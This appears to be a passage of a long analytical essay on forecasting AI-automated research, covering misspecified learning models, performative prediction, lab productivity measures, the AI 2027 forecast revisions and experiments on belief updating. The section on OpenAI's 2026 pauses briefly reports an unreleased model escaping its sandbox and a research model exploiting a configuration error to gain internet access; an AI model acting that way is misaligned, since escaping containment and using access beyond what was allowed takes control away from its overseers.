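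Suppose Dana puts in an effort of 1 in half of all periods and 0.414 in the rest. Her best-fitting return rises to 0.464. She now expects 1.58 at the low effort but gets 1.41, and expects 1.86 at the high effort but gets 2. With noise of standard deviation 1, the average evidence against her model in each period is half the mean squared error of these forecasts, or 0.0124. To reach odds of 20 to 1 against her model, she needs evidence of ln 20, or 3.0, which takes about 240 periods. If she measures progress once a month, that is 20 years.

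For both her and Axel, the number of periods depends heavily on which other effort they try. The table assumes that they keep their usual effort in the other half of the periods.

| Effort in half of the periods | Periods Dana needs | Periods Axel needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 | 12 |
| 1 | 240 | 110 |
| 3 | 21 | 73 |

Axel would soon learn that he is wrong if he stopped automated research completely, because he expects no progress without it and progress of 1 arrives anyway. Dana would learn little by stopping, because after refitting she expects progress of 1.14 in periods without automated research, which is close to 1. She would learn most by increasing her effort far beyond what she thinks sensible.

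If the standard deviation of the noise were 0.1 instead of 1, both would need a hundredth as many periods. They would also have to be willing to compare their models with one outside their own range.

Dana and Axel could learn faster by comparing records. Axel puts in 1.204 more effort than Dana and gets 1.204 more progress, so the return is 1, and the remaining progress of 1 must come from other sources. If half the observations came from each laboratory, Dana would need about 70 in total and Axel about 23. This works only if the laboratories are alike in every other way. Real laboratories also have reasons to keep such records secret. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report on Anthropic's research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that saying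 exactly what drives the speed-up could give others a roadmap for going faster.

### When progress compounds

So far, each period has been like the last, but in AI research, this year's software is the starting point for next year's. Suppose one unit of progress doubles software quality. The quality of Dana's software then doubles 1.414 times per period, while an effort of 1 would double it twice. After ten periods, her software is 58 times worse than it would have been with an effort of 1, even though her results have never been worse than she expected.

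The best effort would also change. If today's progress makes later research more productive, an effort above 1 may be worthwhile. Dana's mistake would then be larger than the table shows, and Axel's high effort might be close to the best one, though he would have chosen it for the wrong reason.

Better AI systems should also make automated research more productive, so θ would rise. Suppose that the true θ rises from 1 to 2 to 4, slowly enough for both directors to settle at each level, and that both allow for changes in θ but not in α.

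| True return, and best effort | Dana's estimate and effort | Axel's estimate and effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.414 | 1.618 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.73 |
| 4 | 2.56 | 4.83 |

At each level their forecasts fit perfectly again, and their errors become smaller in proportion to the true return. But while the true return has quadrupled, Dana's estimate has risen about sixfold and Axel's only threefold. Dana, who thought automated research was unproductive, now reports the fastest acceleration. If the return changed faster than their beliefs could settle, they would never reach these equilibria, which would then be only a rough guide to what they believed.

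### Forecasts that change what they forecast

People who don't run a laboratory can also influence the data if companies or governments act on their forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that affect the outcomes they predict. In its example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes a default more likely.

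D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when people act on a predictive model with parameters θ. A model with parameters θ is performatively stable if no other model predicts the data in D(θ) better. Retraining a stable model on the data it brought about would give the same model back. A model is performatively optimal if it has the smallest error when we judge each model on the data it brings about.

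The stable forecast and the optimal forecast can differ. Suppose some coin tosses favour heads and others favour tails. The forecaster gives the favoured side a probability of 0.5 + θ, and its true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ, so a bolder forecast makes the coin more biased. The stable θ is 0.25, where the forecast and the true probability are both 75%. The optimal θ is 0.33. The forecast is then 83% and the true probability only 77%, but the average squared error is smaller because a more biased coin is easier to predict. A forecaster judged by accuracy can therefore gain by pushing the outcome towards the forecast.

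Suppose AI time horizons would double twice a year if nobody acted on forecasts. Each doubling that people forecast adds a third of a doubling, because companies buy more compute when they expect more from it. A forecaster who starts by predicting 2 doublings sees 2.67. She forecasts 2.67 for the following year, sees 2.89, and eventually settles on 3. From then on she is right every year, but she can't tell from her record that a third of the growth came from people acting on her forecasts. If each forecast doubling instead removed a third of a doubling, because forecasts of fast progress frightened people into slowing down, she would settle on 1.5 and also be right every year.

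Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if small changes in a model have small enough effects on the data and the measure of error is well-behaved. Without these conditions, it may never converge. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), Hardt argues that retraining can converge even when the model's influence is strong, provided that some part of the outcome does not depend on the model. In the example, that part is the two doublings that would happen anyway. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), a review of later work, describes versions of the problem with several forecasters, and one in which people trust a forecaster less after inaccurate predictions.

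The original theory also assumes that a model produces the same data whenever it is used. This describes AI poorly, since a forecast of three doublings would have led to different data in 2023 than in 2026, when budgets were larger. The theory is more useful for identifying a possible error in a forecast than for predicting where forecasts will end up.

### Compute plans and internal measures

The figure of a third of a doubling in the example is invented, and the real size of the effect is unknown. Companies presumably buy more chips when they expect more from them, and those chips then raise the trend that forecasters extrapolate. This is conjecture, however, and METR is confident that faster growth of training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration. If METR is right, forecasts did not cause that acceleration by leading Anthropic to scale up its training compute faster.

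The companies' own measures of AI-assisted research are a more direct source for a director who wants to know θ, but they differ widely. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express. That is double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with another model. METR estimates that progress at the company as a whole is about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

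Infobae reports that METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, because employees answered them with little effort and individual gains do not add up to the same gain for the company. The two figures do not necessarily conflict. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, all the work together would take 54% of the time, a speed-up of about 1.85 times. But a director who relied on the polls would overestimate the return on automated research, as Axel does.

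METR's figure also depends on choices about the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Infobae adds that a document published with one of Anthropic's models had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and Dana and Axel have no comparable estimate. They assume a value for the progress that comes from other sources, which METR tried to measure.

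Some evidence suggests that companies want such measures to guide decisions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to prompt a response, so whoever interprets the measurement can influence what the company does next.

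OpenAI has suggested a different measure, log-perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a fixed set of text it did not see in training. OpenAI published this figure for 13 models, using text from its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, OpenAI proposed the measure as a way to understand progress and help pace it.

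If regulators or companies adopted this proposal, the measure would become performative by design, because a fast fall in perplexity would lead to a slowdown. Companies might also change their behaviour to get a better classification, which Perdomo and colleagues treat as a special case of their theory. For example, a company could move effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which this measure doesn't cover. Its models' perplexity would then fall more slowly while the models kept improving. Nobody has documented this, but the possibility is a reason to use more than one measure.

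### The pauses of August and September 2026

The clearest documented case of decisions that affected the data is OpenAI's two pauses. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. A day later, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the industry to a motor race under a caution flag and noted that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

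OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after the company tightened security and barred internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and covered reinforcement learning and the internal use of frontier models.

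We can only guess how the pauses affected published trends, but we can put a limit on the effect of the September pause. If a capability normally doubles every four months, or about 122 days, and all progress stopped for 11 days, that doubling would take 9% longer. In the earlier example of slowing growth, each doubling took 10% longer than the last, so someone who saw only this one doubling could easily mistake the pause for diminishing returns.

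The same mistake would lower estimates of r. Over three months, 11 lost days would reduce software growth by 12%, while the company's staff and chips kept growing at the same rate. An observer who divided software growth by the growth in staff and chips would estimate r at 1.22 instead of 1.39.

The next doublings would distinguish a pause from diminishing returns. After a pause, the doubling time would return to 122 days, with the whole curve 11 days late, whereas with diminishing returns the doubling times would keep getting longer. OpenAI's new restrictions complicate this test. If agents are less useful without internet access, progress could stay slower after the pause even if ideas weren't getting harder to find.

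OpenAI's own data are mixed. Naam found unexpectedly slow growth on real tasks from June to October, a period that includes both pauses. But the September pause took up less than a tenth of that period, so temporary stops can hardly explain most of the shortfall. The perplexity series shows much faster progress since February, but it measures pretraining, so it would be weak evidence about a pause in reinforcement learning. In November, Kinniment and colleagues still found that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly, which is some evidence against a lasting slowdown.

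OpenAI paused automated research for security reasons, so its decision, unlike Dana's low effort, did not depend on its estimate of the returns. That makes a pause something like an experiment. In the illustration, Axel expects no progress while automated research is stopped, and he would soon find out that he was wrong.

But the September pause stopped both training and the internal use of AI systems, so even a perfect record of those 11 days could not separate the two sources of progress. To separate them, a laboratory would have to stop using AI systems in its research while training continued, for long enough to measure the difference.

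## Forecasters who kept their models and forecasters who changed them

The theorems assume that Dana, Axel, the seller and the overconfident worker never doubt their models, but real people can abandon theirs. Economists have tested in the laboratory how readily people do this, and one group of AI forecasters has published enough of its reasoning to show what it kept and what it changed.

### Two hundred rounds of feedback

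Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, gave people a problem that most get wrong. Out of 100 projects, 15 are successes. A computer picks a project at random and runs a test on it that gives the right result 80% of the time. If the test is positive, how likely is it that the project is a success? The test would be positive for 12 of the 15 successes and 17 of the 85 failures, so the answer is 12 out of 29, or 41%. Many people answer 80%, which ignores how rare successes are, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect.

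The experimenters told half of the 128 students in the experiment both numbers (15 successes, 80% accuracy) and told the other half only that some projects were successes and some were failures. All the students then faced the same problem for 200 rounds. After each round they saw the result, along with an on-screen list of all earlier results. Their answers didn't affect the results, but a good answer improved their chance of winning $25.

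In the first round, 56% of the informed students made the classic mistake and only 5% gave the right answer. The table shows the average final belief after a positive test, including in three variations of the experiment.

| What the students got | Average belief after 200 rounds (correct: 41%) |
|---|---|
| Both numbers | 54% |
| No numbers | 46% |
| Both numbers, and a message after round one that their answer was wrong | 43% |
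| Both numbers, and a running table of how often positive tests meant success | 44% |
| No numbers, and the same running table | 41% |

The students who started with less information learned more. Of the informed students, 13% gave the classic wrong answer in both the first round and the last. About a third of the informed students ended within ten points of that answer, and another third ended within ten points of the frequencies they had seen. Among the uninformed students, 59% ended within ten points of the frequencies.

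Esponda and colleagues trace the difference to confidence. Confident students learned more slowly because they paid less attention to new results and gave each one less weight. In another variation, students could fix their answer at any time and stop looking at feedback. Only half of the informed students chose to see more than 20 rounds, compared with 94% of the uninformed.

We can roughly estimate how little attention they paid. Esponda and colleagues express the strength of a first answer as a number of imaginary past observations, η. If a student then uses m real observations, the weight left on the first answer is η/(η + m). They estimate η at 4.2 for the informed students, which is weak. About 59 of the 200 tests were positive, so a student who used all of them would have kept only 7% of the weight on the first answer. But the informed students' average moved from 64% to 54%, less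 than half of the way to 41%. By my calculation, they moved about as far as they would have if they had used three of the 59 results. The same calculation gives about six for the uninformed students, whose η was 2.2.

This is partly good news. A one-line message that their answer was wrong removed most of the students' error, so they could learn when they had a reason to. Some of the informed students also came to understand their mistake. When the experimenters later gave everyone a problem with new numbers, the informed group did better than the group that had learned only from frequencies.

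Unlike these students, AI forecasters cannot get a message telling them their answer is wrong, and they have nothing like 200 independent rounds. *Mental Models and Learning in Complex Environments* (Dong, Huang and Yu, 2026) describes a follow-up that would test the result in more complex settings, but it is only a plan. Still, the original experiment shows that mistakes can persist despite plentiful, free data, and that a confident explanation at the start makes this more likely.

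### The accelerating curve in AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 with a model that forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that could replace a company's programmers with many fast copies of the best of them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project, and Eli Lifland, one of its authors, built the model with a colleague. The model's two versions had medians of 2027 and 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he suspected the model was missing something.

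The simpler version extended METR's 80% time horizon, which it put at 15 minutes, until the horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland set that requirement at ten years of work, or about 20,000 hours. The authors gave about 40% probability to steady exponential growth and about 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, starting at 4.5 months. On the accelerating curve, n doublings take

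(4.5 / 0.1) · (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

This can never exceed 45 months, however many doublings there are. The starting horizon therefore hardly matters:

| Starting horizon | Months to a ten-year horizon, each doubling 10% shorter | Months with steady 4.5-month doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 37 | 73 |
| 1 second | 42 | 117 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 45 | 234 |

In the model, an AI that could only do tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds would reach superhuman coding just eight months after one that could do 15-minute tasks. The result depends far more on the assumption that each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the last. At 10%, AI would reach ten-year tasks in 37 months, compared with 51 months at 5% and 28 months at 15%. The first version of the model varied many of its inputs at random to reflect uncertainty, but it kept this one fixed.

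A computational physicist pointed this out in a long critique of the code in June 2025. He also fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's data and could hardly tell the fits apart, although one became infinite by 2030 and the other gave a horizon of a few months then. When he ran the model backwards, its formula for how much AI speeds up research implied that progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had himself estimated the speed-up from AI at 3% to 30%.

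Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that several of these points were right. They paid the critic $500 under a scheme for rewarding corrections and agreed that a graph they had circulated didn't represent the model's typical path. They also withdrew one of their arguments for acceleration, which was that companies now release models sooner after training than they used to. Correcting for this makes past progress appear to have accelerated less. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and they challenged critics to build a better model. At first they expected no significant change in their median, but Lifland later added that a significant change was plausible.

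The critique worked a little like the message in the experiment. It could show the forecasters that a particular step was wrong, which is easier to act on than a year of ambiguous benchmark scores, but it couldn't give them the right date.

### The model of December 2025

Six months later the AI Futures Project replaced the model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which still starts from METR's horizons but represents research in more detail. It first estimates when an "Automated Coder" could replace a project's entire programming staff, then how fast AI systems gain research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. Once their taste matches the best human researcher's, AI systems can do all of the research without people.

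With every input at its median, the old accelerating curve gave a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new model gives December 2031. The group split the five years by cause:

| Change | Delay | What kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | about 2 years | mostly the model's structure |
| Experiments need compute as well as researchers | about 1 year | the model's structure |
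| Compute and staff grow more slowly | about 1 year | forecasts of the inputs |
| New values for how time horizons grow | about 1 year | parameters |

About three of the five years came from changes to the model. Only 0.6 years came from new evidence, which showed that 80% horizons had grown more slowly than the old parameters implied. The group concludes that better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did.

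The largest item shows why no amount of data could have done this job. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. In the growth law from the first section, this amounts to setting β to zero, so that ideas never get harder to find. With β above zero, a one-time doubling of research effort speeds up progress for a while, then the growth rate falls back, and software ends up 2^r times better than it would have been. The forecasters had given no weight to this possibility, so no benchmark score could raise it. They write that they hadn't realised they were making the assumption. (A programming error also contributed to the two years.)

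The new model's median result also reverses the old model's on the question that divides Dana and Axel. In the old model, once AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before when only research taste is improving, but the doublings still get shorter in 38% of simulations. A forecaster with this model can learn from data about either outcome, which Dana and Axel can't.

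The rebuilt model still has the old sensitivity. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the new model, against eight in its own. It reports that one of the 33, which determines whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier, could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In Kokotajlo's own figures, a steady exponential delays the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034, with his other settings unchanged. If he also uses the doubling time of about four months seen since companies scaled up reinforcement learning, the date is 2030.

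### What moved each forecast

In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland lists the median forecasts for AGI that he and Kokotajlo have given since 2018, often with the reason for a change. The table also includes their April 2026 revisions. AGI here means AI at least as good as the top human experts at almost all mental work.

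| Date | Forecaster and milestone | Median | Reason | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Lifland, AGI | 2060 → 2050 | two benchmarks rose much faster than he expected | new data |
| December 2024 | Lifland, AGI | 2035 → 2032 | early results from the AI 2027 model, and high scores on a test of AI research | model and data |
| February 2025 | Kokotajlo, AGI | 2027 → 2028 | the argument behind the model's second version | model |
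| July 2025 | Lifland, AGI | 2031 → 2033 | corrections to the model, and evidence that AI can slow programmers down | model and data |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo, AGI | 2028 → end of 2029 | agreement with Greenblatt's view of the year's progress | new data |
| November 2025 | Lifland, AGI | 2033 → 2035 | first results of the rebuilt model | model |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | late 2029 → mid-2028 | faster growth in horizons | parameter |
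| April 2026 | Lifland, Automated Coder | early 2032 → mid-2030 | faster growth in horizons | parameter |

I partly inferred how to classify the April changes. By then the group estimated a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, and Kokotajlo's figures for December show that a change of this kind can move the predicted date by years even if the model's structure stays the same.

A forecast date is a poor record of what a forecaster has learned. In April 2025 Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. He then found serious faults in the model and moved his date for full coding automation to 2032, and later moved it back to mid-2030 after a few months of fast progress. The later dates are for the Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder, so they aren't strictly comparable with the first. His date changed little over the year because two things he learned roughly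 cancelled. He dropped an assumption that ideas never get harder to find, which made the date later, and he found that horizons were growing faster than he had thought, which made it earlier.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote down in advance what would change his mind, which few forecasters do. Continued or faster growth in time horizons would shorten his timelines. So would AI companies' revenue growing fourfold or more in 2026, while growth of twofold or less would lengthen them. He thought a slowdown was more likely than not within a year or two. When horizons kept growing fast, he moved his date earlier, as he had promised. He made no such promise about the speed of takeoff. He expected little evidence about it in the coming year and thought that disputes over how to model it mattered more than evidence about its parameters.

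The group changed its model again later in 2026. The time horizon is awkward to extrapolate because nobody knows how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds a second measure, coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up programmers. The group is more confident about how much uplift full automation would require. Each forecaster now weights three ways of estimating the date. The new version also accounts for the training a company must do before its models benefit from better algorithms.

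The same update puts the actual pace of events at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The scenario has its superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If the ratio stayed the same, the real one would arrive between about June 2027 and January 2028. Kokotajlo's April median was later than that, so even he didn't expect progress to accelerate as fast as it does in the scenario.

### People who expect slower progress

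Some forecasters have barely changed their predictions. According to the AI Futures Project, the inventor Ray Kurzweil has forecast human-level AI by 2029 since 1999, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has since 2001 given it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Both forecasts once looked extreme and now look ordinary. A constant date can therefore come from a good model or from an unwillingness to reconsider, and to tell which, we would need to know what observations would have changed the forecast.

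Other forecasters kept their model and changed its inputs, which is how learning inside a model should work. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model originally gave a date of 2040 with his preferred settings. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with the newer figures the same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Surveys of AI academics give much later dates, but it is hard to say what model those dates are based on. In a 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every possible task and 2116 for machines being able to do every human occupation, although the two questions sound almost equivalent. If the wording can shift the median by 69 years, a later survey could give a different date without anyone having learned anything about AI.

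One would expect people with long timelines to predict slow progress on benchmarks and to change their minds when progress is fast, as Lifland did in 2022. He had discounted short timelines because he thought people working on AI safety were biased towards them. Then he found that he and the crowd had badly underestimated progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and he shortened his median timeline by ten years.

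But someone can expect a long timeline without forecasting slow progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares people who expect high-level machine intelligence before 2030 with those who expect it later. The first group tended to predict higher scores, for example on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. The article says that someone could also have a long timeline because they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards such intelligence. It calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a start-up whose founders expect a slower transition. A high score changes Lifland's date but has little effect on theirs, although both sides accept the score.

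### Evidence that may not settle the dispute

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology brought together researchers from leading AI companies, academics, officials and forecasters to discuss the automation of AI research. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that people with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards very advanced AI, and the other slower progress that would level off much earlier. The two groups made different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data on automation "may be insufficient to resolve conflicting perspectives". It may therefore be hard to detect an extreme intelligence explosion in advance, or to rule one out.

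For example, a successful machine-learning researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Some observers think reports like this describe the beginning of a feedback loop. Others compare AI tools to spreadsheets, which saved office workers a lot of time when they replaced paper but did not improve themselves. Both groups would expect researchers to report time savings like these.

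People can disagree in this way without strong prior commitments. In *Extracting Models From Data Sets*, Fréchette, Vespa and Yuksel (2025) gave students identical data and asked them to work out what predicted the outcome. The students did well on average but consistently disagreed about which variables mattered, with some ignoring relevant variables and others relying on irrelevant ones. Experts will probably disagree about the record of AI progress too, since it is messier than a small data set designed by an experimenter and companies only partly disclose it.

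I think Toner and colleagues are right about the shape of the curve and too pessimistic about everything else. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates by a year and a half or more in one quarter because of data, and they rewrote their model because outsiders could read the code. No new observation has decided whether doublings get shorter after full automation, and none could have, because we would see much the same data under both answers until then (see the first section). Toner and colleagues want companies to disclose more about how far AI has automated their research, and they think better indicators would be valuable even if they are hard to interpret.

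### When people give up a wrong model

Economists have several theories about when a wrong model survives, and they make different predictions about forecasters.

The economists Tristan Gagnon-Bartsch, Matthew Rabin and Joshua Schwartzstein proposed in 2021 that people attend only to what is relevant under their model. Esponda and colleagues cite other researchers' finding that Indonesian seaweed farmers kept choosing a poor pod size. The farmers had plenty of evidence about pod size but never examined it, because they didn't think it mattered. Such a mistake can last even if attention takes almost no effort. But people may switch models when their current one turns out to be wrong about something they do watch.

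This theory implies that AI forecasters will abandon only the errors their own model leads them to look for. The AI Futures Project built its forecast on time horizons, so it noticed quickly when horizons departed from the curve. Someone who thinks that only compute matters would track chips and spending, and might never record how much faster AI makes researchers. They could go through the whole beginning of a takeoff without noticing anything that contradicted their model. If the theory is right, an easy remedy is to have someone with the opposite model choose some of the measurements.

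In *Which misspecifications persist?* (2023), Fudenberg and Lanzani study a large population in which each generation learns from the results of the one before, and models spread if they lead to more successful actions. Now and then a few people adopt a slightly broader model. The old model persists if the broader one doesn't explain the data any better, or if it does but leads to a worse action.

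No newcomer can therefore overturn a self-confirming equilibrium. Progress in Dana's laboratory is exactly what she expects. A new researcher who allowed for any value of α, the progress from other sources, would find many combinations of α and the return that fit her records, but none that fit better than hers, so he would have no evidence to persuade anyone. The seller from the fifth section is much more vulnerable to a newcomer. Someone who dropped the seller's limits on the demand curve would find the true line in the sales records, always charge 2, and earn 68 per period instead of 66.7.

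Forecasters are closer to the seller. Their models don't fit perfectly and they publish their errors, so critics can offer a model that fits better. The theory predicts that a wrong forecast of AI progress will usually be abandoned sooner than a laboratory's wrong belief about its own returns to research. Fudenberg and Lanzani also find that groups whose members all have the same preferences and share little with outsiders are more likely to keep a wrong model, because everyone takes the same action and nobody produces contrasting data. This is another reason to worry more about the laboratories. But the prediction for forecasters assumes that people adopt the more accurate forecast. A dramatic forecast could spread instead if it attracts more readers.

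Their theory also allows for someone to drop one wrong assumption, keep the others, and end up acting worse than before, because the estimate can move too far in the direction of the correction. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model, all four of the listed changes pushed the date later, and within months new data had moved it earlier again. This looks like overshooting, though we won't know until we see when full automation of coding arrives.

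Fudenberg and Lanzani also cite two papers, one by Cuimin Ba and one by Giacomo Lanzani, about people who test their own model. Such a test could be slow to reject a belief in steady growth. In the earlier example, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and the curve becomes infinite after 40 months. An observer needed about 32 of those months to detect the acceleration. A forecaster who waited for evidence that strong would keep the wrong model for most of the takeoff. If he accepted weaker evidence, he would switch sooner, but he would also switch by mistake more often.

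Forecasters who only suspect that their model is wrong behave differently, because they can act on the suspicion without a rival model. Lifland moved the new model's median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to account for limitations and mistakes he couldn't identify, and moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo kept his median and widened the range on both sides. He wrote that he didn't trust the model very much on timelines and trusted it even less on takeoff, but that he trusted no other single method more.
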